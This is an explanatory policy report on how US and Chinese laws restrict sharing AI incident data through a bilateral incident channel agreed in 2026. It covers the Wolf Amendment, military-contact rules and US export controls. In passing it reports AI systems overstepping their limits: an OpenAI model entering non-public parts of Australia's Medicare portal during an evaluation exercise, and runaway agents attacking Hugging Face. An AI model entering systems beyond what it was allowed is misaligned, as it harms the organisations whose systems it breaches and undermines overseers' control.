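# Legal barriers in the US and China to sharing AI incident data with each other

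## What an AI incident report contains and who would send it

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a state visit to Washington by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. An AI incident is a harmful or dangerous event that involves an AI system, such as an AI agent breaking into a network that nobody told it to enter, or a criminal group using a model to attack hospitals. The agreement is a political understanding between the two presidents and did not change either country's statutes. Existing statutes, most of which legislators wrote with spies, exporters or privacy in mind, still govern what an official, a company or a researcher may send to the other country.

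Which legal barriers apply depends mostly on what an incident report contains and who sends it to whom. "Incident data" means any information about an AI incident, from a one-line warning to a full copy of the model. The "incident channel" is the link the US and Chinese governments agreed on in September.

### The agreement and its state in early December 2026

The idea predates the September summit by a few months. During President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, as Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place within the two countries' trade consultations, just before Xi travelled to Washington, according to *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (杨, 2026). That is why the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has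 done most of the talking about AI emergencies. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on an emergency hotline. He wanted protocols for the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Beijing did not confirm the hotline as quickly. When a reporter asked about it on 24 September, Guo suggested asking China's "competent department" without naming it, according to 钛媒体's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？*. Chinese data laws often use much the same phrase for the body whose approval they require, and often don't name that body either.

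Both governments published their versions within a day of the summit's end. In China's official English text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agree to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Chinese original, in 新华社's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), uses the word 事件, which can mean any event, including an accident or an attack.

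The American version is in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, which uses "super intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred term, where China writes AI. The two countries will hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*) and open a channel for "SI incidents". The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to the new name, but the Chinese text keeps "AI". The White House seems to use the two terms as synonyms, so the difference is probably stylistic.

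Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kinds of notifications each side would give the other. The two armed forces are to sign a separate memorandum on communication in military emergencies, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

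Officials on both sides also set limits at once. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. On 28 September, Guo said that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington through the new dialogue, according to 每经网's *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (2026).

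Bessent gave a fuller American account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and he confirmed the plan for a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports him as saying that each government would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This is narrower than the September texts. Because private companies run the leading American models, a company would have to tell Washington before Washington could tell Beijing.

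EconoTimes reported on 17 November that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On Monday of that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Commerce would also have to license many of the more technical kinds of incident data.

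It is unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. In the remarks AsiaOne carried, Bessent did not mention a separate session on the incident channel. On 24 November, a picture caption in Gilad Abiri's opinion article for 财新网, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed the next dialogue for November, without a date. Officials may have met without publicity, or in the last days of the month. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

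### Seven kinds of incident data

There is no agreed format for an alert, so we can only guess what one would contain, but the likely contents are familiar from ordinary cybersecurity work. They fall into seven kinds, which the laws of both countries treat very differently from one another.

1. A bare warning. It tells the recipient that something has happened, when, what sort of system it involves and what to watch for. It may be three sentences long. It holds no personal data and nothing that would help anyone build a model.

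2. Network indicators. These are the technical traces by which a defender can recognise an attack: the internet addresses it came from, the web domains it used, and file fingerprints. A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file, so that somebody else can spot the same file without ever receiving a copy. Security teams exchange such lists daily. An internet address can sometimes lead to a person, which may bring in privacy law.

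3. Logs and transcripts with users' data. A log is a step-by-step record of what a system did, and a transcript holds what a user typed and what the model answered. Investigators need them to find out why an agent went wrong. They may also contain names, private messages, passwords or medical details, often of people who had nothing to do with the incident.

4. Descriptions of unrepaired software flaws. If an agent got in through a hole that the software's maker has not yet closed, a description of the hole lets the recipient defend itself. It also lets the recipient attack everybody else who runs the same software.

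5. Technical details of the model. These include its design, its training methods, the tools it could use and its results on safety tests. Another developer would want them in order to judge whether its own model could fail in the same way. A competitor would want most of them anyway.

6. Model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run a copy. It is hard to think of an emergency in which one government would hand them to the other. They could still come up, for example if a stolen model were running on a server in the other country. Even then a file fingerprint (kind 2) might be enough to find it.

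7. Intelligence on who is responsible. This covers the names of suspects, intercepted messages and a government's own assessment of who was behind an attack. The facts may be harmless in themselves and still reveal how the government learned them, which is why so much of this material is secret.

The order is very roughly from least to most sensitive, with many exceptions. For example, a log full of medical records is more sensitive than a general description of how a company trains its models. Real files also contain several kinds of information at once. If one page of a forty-page report needs a licence, the sender cannot lawfully send the whole report without that licence. The sender can wait for permission or remove the page, but removing it requires an available person who knows both the law and the technology.

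### What OpenAI disclosed about the Medicare portal

A first disclosure may contain little, as a case from Australia suggests. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients or clients, according to EconoTimes. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the Australian government learned of the incident only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

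In that short form, the disclosure is only a warning (kind 1). It identifies the system and the month, describes what the model was doing, and reports "no evidence" of access to patients' records. The portal's operator would need much more. With the internet addresses the model connected from (kind 2), it could search its own records for other visits. "No evidence" of access is weaker than evidence of no access, and an outsider could check it only with the logs (kind 3). If the model got in through a software flaw, the operator would need a description of that flaw (kind 4). To judge whether a later model would do the same thing, it would need to know something about how OpenAI trained and tested this one (kind 5). The weights would be of little use. The operator did not need intelligence on who was responsible, because OpenAI had identified itself, but in a US–China incident responsibility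 may be the first thing in dispute.

At least two months passed between the event and the report to Canberra, even though Australia is a close American ally and none of the US restrictions aimed at China prevented an earlier report. Companies can be slow to report for other reasons, so repealing all of those restrictions would not by itself produce a fast warning.

### Four routes from sender to recipient

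The incident channel runs from government to government and is one of four routes by which incident data could pass between the US and China. Officials on both sides of this channel usually have second-hand information, because a company or laboratory saw the event first.

A company can also send data directly to a foreign government, as in the Medicare case. This may be the quickest way to reach the people in danger, but the company's own government may dislike being bypassed.

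Companies usually share cybersecurity incident information directly with each other. According to 信報財經新聞, Bessent has blamed OpenAI's management for an attack by runaway agents on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools. In an incident like this, the developer and the victim are both companies, and their engineers could in principle resolve the technical issues together.

The last route is from one researcher to another. A safety tester in Beijing might email a colleague at an American university about a dangerous behaviour she has found in a widely used model, or publish a paper about it.

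Sending the same file can be lawful by one of these routes and unlawful by another, because few of the relevant laws depend on content alone. Many also depend on who sends the information, who receives it, or whether it is already public. Suppose a Chinese company holds a log of its own AI agent attacking an American hospital. If the company gives the log to the Chinese government, the government can decide whether to pass it through the incident channel. If the company sends the log directly to the FBI, it is subject to a Chinese rule that forbids giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If it sends the log to the hospital's security contractor, that rule does not cover the transfer, because the contractor is a private firm, but China's general controls on data exports may still apply.

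Under US law, the legality of sharing a report can also depend on how it is shared and who shares it. Suppose a US developer writes a report on how its model got out of a test environment. The developer will generally need a licence to email the report privately to a Chinese company on the Entity List, a US list of restricted foreign organisations. If it posts the report on the open web, the report will usually fall outside export control. A public announcement can therefore be legally easier than a private warning, which is a problem when the report describes an unrepaired flaw. For US officials, the rules depend on where they work. The Wolf Amendment, a clause in US spending laws, restricts bilateral dealings with China by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), but not by the Treasury.

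### The agencies on each side

No single office in either country can clear a whole incident report. These are the bodies most likely to have a say.

| Body | Its part in an incident |
|---|---|
| US Treasury Department | Has led the talks on the channel; its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers financial sanctions |
| US State Department | Conducts diplomacy with Beijing |
| OSTP | Advises the president on science and technology |
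| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Part of the Commerce Department; runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and the Entity List |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Also in Commerce; tests advanced AI models |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Warns American network operators about attacks and software flaws |
| US Justice Department, including the FBI | Investigates crimes; enforces limits on sending Americans' sensitive personal data to China |
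| US intelligence agencies | Hold most of the secret material on who is responsible |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | Speaks for Beijing and handles formal diplomatic contact |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Main regulator of data exports |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees the telecoms and software industries; collects reports of software flaws |
| Ministry of Public Security | Runs the police, including cybercrime investigations |
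| Ministry of State Security | Handles intelligence and counter-espionage |
| Chinese Ministry of Commerce | Controls exports of sensitive technology |
| Chinese Ministry of Justice | Deals with many foreign requests for evidence |

### Statutes, regulations, licences and waivers

A statute is a law that Congress passes in the United States, or that the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes in China. The Wolf Amendment and China's 2021 Data Security Law are both statutes. Officials cannot change a statute, even in an urgent case, unless its text gives them some discretion.

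A regulation is a set of rules that a government body writes under powers given by a statute. The EAR are regulations, so BIS can amend them without a vote in Congress. Amendments usually take weeks or months, but the government can act much faster against a particular company, as it did in June 2026 when it placed controls on Anthropic's models.

A licence is permission for a particular transaction that a rule would otherwise forbid. The sender applies, describes what it wants to send and to whom, and waits for a decision. Chinese laws more often use the terms "approval" or "security assessment" for processes that work in a broadly similar way. With a waiver, an official sets a rule aside for one case or a class of cases, if the law gives that official the power to do so. Some rules also contain exemptions, which apply automatically without an application. In an emergency, an exemption is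 far more useful than a licence because a sender who qualifies can act at once. For a licence or a waiver, the sender must find the right official, and under some Chinese laws it must first work out which ministry that official belongs to.

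## The Wolf Amendment and other US limits on official contact with China

The Wolf Amendment, the best-known US limit on official contact with China, covers only NASA and OSTP, which must meet certain conditions before they spend money on bilateral work with China. Neither has led the talks on the incident channel. The amendment does not apply to the Treasury, State or Commerce Departments, so it does not bar the channel, although it could keep OSTP's AI staff out of it.

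Frank Wolf, the Virginia Republican who wrote the amendment, chaired the House subcommittee that writes NASA's budget. The Center for Space Policy and Strategy (2025) notes that China had alarmed other governments by destroying a satellite in a 2007 weapons test. The US government was also still trying to encourage China to become a capitalist democracy, and some officials thought joint space projects would help. Wolf disagreed, and Congress has kept the amendment ever since.

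### The text in force in December 2026

The Wolf Amendment is part of the annual act that funds the Commerce and Justice Departments, NASA and several science offices, so the current rule is in the latest version of that act.

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, that law was H.R. 6938. President Trump signed it on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The clause is section 526, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). NASA and OSTP may not use the act's money for any policy, program, order or contract to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company. NASA also may not use it to host official Chinese visitors at its facilities.

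Congress had not passed a full budget for fiscal 2027 when that year began on 1 October, but it had passed a stopgap (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Trump signed it on 2 September (Williams, 2026, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*). The stopgap lets agencies keep spending under the "authority and conditions" of the 2026 acts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) leaves out two provisions of the Commerce, Justice and science act, one that cancels some old Justice Department money and one that moves funds around for the weather agency. Section 526 is not one of these exceptions, so it still applies.

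The stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. The clause will very probably remain in force after that, because the House committee's full-year bill, which Congress has not passed, repeats section 526 word for word.

### NASA, OSTP and everybody else

The fiscal 2026 text of the clause does not include the National Space Council, which coordinates space policy from the White House. Some earlier versions did, and descriptions of the clause often list the council as a third body.

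The same act funds most of the Commerce Department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security and the institute that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but section 526 restricts only how NASA and OSTP use the money. Section 532 places a much lighter duty on Commerce, which must tell the Appropriations Committees every quarter about any official trip to China and the reason for it. The center's staff could therefore travel to Beijing before Congress was told about the trip.

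Other acts fund the Treasury and the State Department. The clause also does not name the National Security Council, which advises the president on security and foreign policy. If the White House wants one of its own staff on a call with Chinese officials, it can choose someone from the council.

OSTP still matters because it helped write the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, and because its director, Michael Kratsios, has publicly set limits on what the dialogue with China should become. The clause also covers more than OSTP's meetings with Chinese officials. OSTP may not use the money to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" a bilateral program. On a literal reading, an OSTP engineer who helped draft the two governments' incident reporting form at a Treasury official's request would be helping to design a bilateral program, even if she never spoke to anyone on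 the Chinese side.

OSTP may be able to avoid this restriction by using borrowed staff. It has long relied on specialists whom other agencies lend to it and continue to pay. Under section 3 of the act, "this Act" refers only to the division in which the words appear, so section 526 does not restrict the money that pays a specialist on the Energy Department's payroll. The argument is weak, because her desk and travel would probably still be paid for from OSTP's budget.

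### Bilateral and multilateral contact

The clause does not define "bilateral". The fullest official reading is *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose views on the law the executive branch normally treats as binding. It concludes that the ban covers only arrangements that are both two-sided and in some sense cooperative. For example, OSTP sits on the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, where it may help impose terms on a Chinese buyer. Under the opinion, this counts as regulation, which the clause does not cover, because the buyer has to accept the terms if it wants the deal.

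The ban also does not cover multilateral meetings, although NASA has at times applied it more broadly. In 2013, organisers of a conference on distant planets at a NASA centre in California turned away Chinese scientists, citing the law, and several American astronomers threatened a boycott. Wolf, who wrote the clause, then told NASA's administrator in a letter that it mainly restricted bilateral dealings and did not require the exclusion. NASA reversed the decision.

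Under this distinction, OSTP staff could describe a runaway AI agent at a UN meeting attended by Chinese diplomats, or publish a warning for the whole world, but telephoning the same warning to the Chinese government alone would be legally riskier. A single one-way message might not count as coordination, but a conversation about what to do next almost certainly would. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding a third country to the call would make it multilateral. The case for calling it multilateral would be reasonable if the third country had a real part in the incident, but much weaker if it was included only to get around the restriction.

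The ban also covers Chinese-owned companies, so an OSTP official trying to resolve a technical problem directly with a Chinese AI developer would face the same restriction as one calling a Chinese ministry.

### What NASA or OSTP must certify

Two things can lift the ban. Congress can pass a later law that specifically authorises the activity. The September understanding between Trump and Xi is not such a law, because Congress did not enact it. Otherwise, NASA or OSTP can certify the activity itself, in these steps:

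1. The agency consults the FBI.
2. It certifies that the activity poses "no risk" of passing China technology, data or other information "with national security or economic security implications".
3. It certifies that the activity will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.
4. At least 30 days before the activity, it sends the certification to the House and Senate Appropriations Committees and to the FBI. The certification must describe the purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time.

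An agency must consult the FBI, but the FBI has no formal veto. The committees do not have to approve anything, or even reply. Politicians sometimes describe the procedure as stricter than it is. For example, *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), by the House Select Committee on China, refers to "specific authorization from Congress and the FBI". The difference may be small in practice, because an agency that ignored the FBI's objections would risk trouble with the committees that set its budget. It matters in an emergency, however, because the agency doesn't have to wait for anyone else's approval.

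Section 526 requires a 30-day wait and has no exception for emergencies. It also requires details, such as the agenda and participants, that a planner can list a month before a conference but not a month before an accident.

The "no risk" test is even harder to meet. A bare warning that a certain type of agent is attacking hospitals might pass, but a description of an unrepaired software flaw has obvious national security implications, as do most technical details of a leading model. The more serious the incident, the harder it is for an official to honestly certify that telling China about it carries no risk. Officials also can't weigh that risk against the danger of saying nothing.

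### The 2011 dispute over OSTP's talks

The clause became law on 15 April 2011. Government lawyers disagree about whether OSTP violated it three weeks later or exercised the president's constitutional powers.

Armstrong's (2011) testimony to a House subcommittee, *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, set out the undisputed facts. On 6 May OSTP's director, John Holdren, opened and closed a US–China dialogue on innovation policy and met the Chinese science minister. One American aim was to persuade China to drop purchasing and intellectual property rules that the US government thought discriminatory. On 8 May OSTP gave a dinner for the Chinese guests. Over the next two days Holdren spoke repeatedly, on climate science and other subjects, at a much larger meeting that the Treasury and the State Department had convened. OSTP put its total costs at about $3,500, including the dinner and the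 time of nine employees.

The next day, Wolf wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to ask whether OSTP had broken the law.

The Justice Department answered first, arguing in its opinion of 19 September that the president alone conducts American diplomacy. He decides when to talk to a foreign government, what to discuss and who will do the talking. Congress can refuse funding or attach conditions to it, but it can't use those conditions to control a power that it could not control directly. The department concluded that Holdren's meetings were diplomacy, so the clause was unconstitutional as applied to them and to the work that made them possible, such as staff preparation, travel, translation and small gifts.

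A few months after the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, OSTP asked whether its director could meet Chinese officials and technical experts to discuss working together on such problems. The opinion called talks about joint responses to an international crisis "quintessential diplomatic activities". Talks about a joint response to an AI incident that threatens both countries would seem to qualify easily.

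The opinion left part of the clause in effect. Congress may still restrict work that carries out an agreement diplomats have already made, as long as the work is not itself diplomatic. The opinion's example is a conference at which American businesses work out how to meet energy targets from a US–China agreement. Congress could refuse to fund OSTP's part in that conference. Follow-up work that helps officials prepare for the next round of talks would remain protected.

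Applied to AI incidents, this reasoning protects OSTP staff who help negotiate the channel's rules. It probably also protects an official who warns Beijing of an incident, because that is communication between governments. Its application is less clear once the channel is running. OSTP engineers who spend three weeks comparing logs with Chinese engineers could be conducting diplomacy or merely carrying out an existing agreement, and the opinion gives no clear test for deciding which.

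The GAO replied to Wolf on 11 October. It found the clause's meaning plain and noted that OSTP did not deny doing what the clause forbade. It declined to consider whether the clause was constitutional because, Armstrong explained, the GAO leaves that question to the courts and applies statutes as written until a court rules.

The GAO also found that OSTP had violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal officials to spend more than Congress has made available. When Congress bans spending on a purpose, the amount available for it is zero, so the GAO counted the full $3,500 as overspending.

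The two offices answered different questions. The GAO decided that OSTP had broken the clause as written, and the Justice Department decided that this wording could not bind OSTP in these circumstances. Only a court could settle which finding prevails, and the GAO knew of none that had considered the clause. A court case seems unlikely, because the executive branch probably would not sue itself and federal courts seldom let individual members of Congress sue over this kind of injury.

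The Supreme Court later weakened the Justice Department's position slightly. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), it held that only the president can recognise foreign states, but it declined to endorse the government's much broader claim that the president has exclusive power over diplomatic relations. Congress also added a certification procedure to the clause the year after the original 2011 version, so a defender of the current text can argue that it delays the president's chosen diplomats without forbidding them to act. The president's lawyers would presumably answer that a 30-day delay amounts to a ban if the crisis lasts only two days.

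Congress cut OSTP's budget for fiscal 2012 by about a third, to $4.5 million. Press reports at the time attributed the cut partly to Wolf's anger over the China meetings, which had involved only a dinner and some staff time. The Antideficiency Act also provides for disciplinary action against individual officials, and criminal penalties for knowing violations. Prosecution seems very unlikely while the Justice Department holds to its 2011 opinion. Still, a cautious White House lawyer might prefer to leave OSTP off the call, because the Treasury can make it without raising these questions.

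### NASA's exchanges of safety data with China

The Wolf Amendment has applied to NASA for 15 years, and in that time NASA has exchanged some data with China for safety and scientific purposes.

The first well-known case involved China's Chang'e 4 probe, which landed on the far side of the Moon on 3 January 2019. NASA had discussed with the Chinese space agency whether an American lunar orbiter could observe the dust from the landing. NASA shared the orbiter's planned path, and China supplied the time and place of the landing. NASA said it had followed guidance from the administration and Congress, and the two agencies agreed to share any significant findings with other countries at a UN meeting. The orbiter was not in the best position at the moment of landing, but it photographed the site at the end of the month.

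In 2021 China gave NASA data on the orbit of its Tianwen-1 spacecraft so that NASA could check for close approaches and reduce the risk of a collision at Mars. Tianwen-1 had reached Mars on 10 February, joining American, European, Indian and Emirati craft in orbit. NASA's acting administrator, Steve Jurczyk, disclosed the exchange in March, and the Chinese space agency said that the two sides had been in contact about it from January to March. NASA described the exchange as limited and as normal good practice among operators. It did not publish a certification, so it is unknown how long the paperwork took.

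A later case involved no danger but shows more of the procedure. In August 2023 China invited foreign scientists to apply to study rocks its Chang'e 5 mission had brought back from the Moon. About four months later NASA told researchers with NASA grants that it had certified the activity to Congress and that they could apply. One certification covered a group of people whom NASA could not have listed individually at the time. The recipients China chose in April 2025 included Brown University and Stony Brook University.

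The most recent case is the most useful comparison for AI. At a space congress in Sydney in October 2025, NASA official Alvin Drew said that the Chinese space agency had just contacted NASA about a possible collision between a Chinese and an American satellite. China proposed to move its satellite and asked NASA to keep the American one where it was. Drew described this as a first. For years, NASA had sent such notes to China and moved its own satellites.

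Operators usually learn of a close approach only days in advance, so NASA could not have given Congress 30 days' notice of that exchange. NASA may have certified this kind of message in advance, or it may consider a brief safety warning outside the clause. Drew did not say which. Receiving a warning costs almost nothing and passes no American data to China, so the Sydney case is weak evidence about what NASA may send. The earlier notes that NASA itself sent to China for years are better evidence, because Congress apparently did not treat them as violations.

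These examples are only partly reassuring for AI. A satellite warning contains little more than two orbits and a time, which either country could largely work out from its own tracking. Spacecraft also take months to reach Mars, which leaves plenty of time for a month's notice. An AI incident may come without warning, and the other country often could not discover the useful details for itself.

### Military contact under section 1201

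An older restriction covers contact between the US military and China's People's Liberation Army. Section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000 bars the defence secretary from authorising an exchange that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 subjects. They include nuclear operations, surveillance, military space operations, classified or restricted information, and a broad category of other advanced capabilities. Military AI would easily fit into that last category.

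Unlike the Wolf Amendment, the section does not begin with a general ban or require 30 days' notice before each contact. The defence secretary decides whether a particular exposure is "inappropriate", a word the statute does not define, and can therefore decide quickly. Search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations are exempt.

While section 1201 has been in force, the two armed forces have agreed on several measures to avoid accidents, including a defence telephone link in 2008 and memoranda in 2014 on announcing major military activities and on behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet. The law is therefore unlikely to block the new memorandum on military emergencies that they are due to sign. An American officer could probably tell a Chinese counterpart that a drone had malfunctioned and was not attacking. Section 1201 would matter if the officer explained why it malfunctioned, because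 the explanation could expose the drone's software and sensors. A more basic problem in practice is that Chinese officers have sometimes not answered the telephone link.

### Proposals to keep, extend or repeal the clause

Supporters of the Wolf Amendment mostly worry that ordinary scientific cooperation helps China's armed forces. The House Select Committee on China reviewed NASA-supported research with Chinese institutions, several of which had links to China's defence industry. The Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (June 2026) called for strict enforcement. This concern is reasonable for long research projects, in which knowledge passes gradually and nobody checks every email. It applies much less to a three-sentence warning about a dangerous AI agent. The committee's evidence also concerns NASA, so it is little help in deciding whether OSTP should join emergency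 talks.

Critics reply that the clause has achieved little, since China has built its own space station and brought back rocks from the far side of the Moon since 2011, all without NASA. But China might have advanced even faster with American help. Critics argue more convincingly that the clause makes officials too cautious. The 2013 conference showed that officials may refuse contact that the law allows, because nobody at NASA gets into trouble for turning down a Chinese scientist.

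Repealing the Wolf Amendment would help the incident channel by letting OSTP's specialists take part without a constitutional argument, but it would not remove any restrictions on the data that American companies hold.

There is more activity in the other direction. H.R. 4360, the Frank Wolf Space Security Act, would have Congress turn the yearly clause into permanent law and extend it to the National Space Council. Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, is the sponsor. PRIA's *Frank Wolf Space Security Act*, a summary of the bill, lists no cosponsors. The main differences are these:

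| | Original clause, 2011 | Clause in force, December 2026 | H.R. 4360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | NASA, OSTP | NASA, OSTP | NASA, OSTP, National Space Council |
| Money | Funds from that spending law | Funds from the yearly act, as the stopgap continues them | Federal funds generally |
| Certification | None | Yes, after consulting the FBI | Yes, after consulting the FBI |
| Notice | None | 30 days, to two committees and the FBI | 30 days, to four committees and the FBI |
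| Duration | One fiscal year | Until Congress next changes or drops it | Permanent |

Because the bill would cover federal funds generally, it would probably also settle the argument about borrowed staff. It would still not restrict the Treasury, State and Commerce departments. Webster introduced it in July 2025, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 4360 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as being before the House science committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which looks very unlikely.

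A rule proposed by the White House budget office on how the government awards grants could matter more. According to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), it would in effect extend the Wolf limits from NASA's grants to all federally funded research. That article, in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, is an account of a *Washington Post* report. The *Post* analysed 50,000 of the nearly half a million public comments and found that about 88 percent of those were negative. People who dislike a rule are more likely to comment, so this is a poor guide to what scientists in general think, but it suggests a lot of organised opposition.

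The rule could affect an American university team that uses a federal grant to study a dangerous model with a laboratory in Beijing, though it would not affect a call between the two governments. Such a team might well notice a problem before either government did. Smith reported that the stopgap prevents the budget office from putting the rule into effect. That restriction ends on 11 December unless Congress renews it.

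## US export controls on technical information

US export controls let Americans send China most warnings about an AI incident, but they can delay the tools and detailed know-how that engineers might ask for next. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Unlike the Wolf Amendment, these rules apply to companies, universities and private individuals. Licence requirements also depend heavily on the recipient. For example, an American company may send certain cybersecurity tools to a Chinese hospital without a licence, but would need one to send them to the Chinese police.

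### How information becomes an export

The EAR cover information as well as goods. BIS defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. A drawing, a manual or a spoken remark can qualify. The definition also lists "models" among the forms technology can take, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the word has been there since at least 1996 and so cannot have meant AI models.

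BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, including by email. The definition also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an employee of an AI company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen who is on the company's incident team on a work visa, the employee has exported it to China. American citizens and green-card holders are not foreign persons under this rule.

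According to BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in conversation or writing. An engineer can therefore release technology by sharing her screen with a foreign person on a video call, even if she doesn't send a file.

These definitions establish only that the EAR apply. Whether the sender needs a licence depends mostly on the destination and on the item's entry in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Items that are subject to the EAR but not listed there are classified as EAR99. They can usually go to China without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use triggers a separate restriction, such as the Entity List.

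The word "required" narrows many of the entries further, limiting control to the part of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In BIS's example, the list controls a product that operates at 400 MHz or above. Three production techniques get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding two more gets it past 400. Only the last two are "required" technology. Similarly, an incident report could discuss a controlled tool at length but contain controlled technology only where it explains how to build the tool.

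### The exemption for published information

Unclassified technology and software fall outside the EAR once they are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting them on an open website or handing them out at an open conference is enough, according to the government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that can be used to make firearms.

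The rule also lets an author who intends to publish a paper send drafts to foreign co-authors, journal editors or researchers doing fundamental research. An American safety researcher could therefore email a colleague in Beijing an unpublished paper about a dangerous model behaviour, as long as she intended to publish it. The rule would not cover a memo that she intended to keep private.

Publishing information normally requires no permission from BIS, so it is the fastest way to avoid a licence requirement. But publishing is least useful for the data most likely to need a licence, such as unpatched software flaws or the weights of dangerous models, because nobody could responsibly make them public.

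### How the seven kinds of incident data fare

BIS has not published a guide to AI incidents, so the table below shows how the general rules apply when the recipient is not on a restricted list.

| Kind of incident data | Position under the EAR | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare warning | Not controlled | It does not explain how to make or use a controlled item |
| 2. Network indicators | Not controlled | Internet addresses and file fingerprints identify an attack without explaining how to build one |
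| 3. Logs and transcripts | Possibly controlled | They may contain a user's chip designs, or a model's instructions for writing attack software |
| 4. Unrepaired software flaws | Possibly controlled | The flaw itself is free to share, but some know-how for exploiting it is not |
| 5. Technical details of the model | Possibly controlled | The list has no general entry for training methods, but it covers much information about advanced chips |
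| 6. Model weights | Best treated as controlled | Sending them abroad is an export, and BIS can demand a licence overnight |
| 7. Intelligence on who is responsible | Mostly not controlled | Secrecy laws are the real obstacle |

The first two kinds of information are fairly safe to share under US export controls. BIS confirms in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that its cybersecurity controls do not cover descriptions of attackers' tactics, the names of products that may contain a flaw, or alerts to network owners who may have been attacked. A useful first warning could include all three.

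When an incident report includes technical details of a model, controls on hardware information may be a bigger obstacle than controls on AI information. Commerce's control list generally covers the information needed to develop or produce a listed chip, so more engineering documents need a licence each time Commerce adds chips. Chip restrictions like those of November 2026 could affect incident reports mainly in this way. A company may still tell Beijing which chips its model was running on, because that does not help anyone make them.

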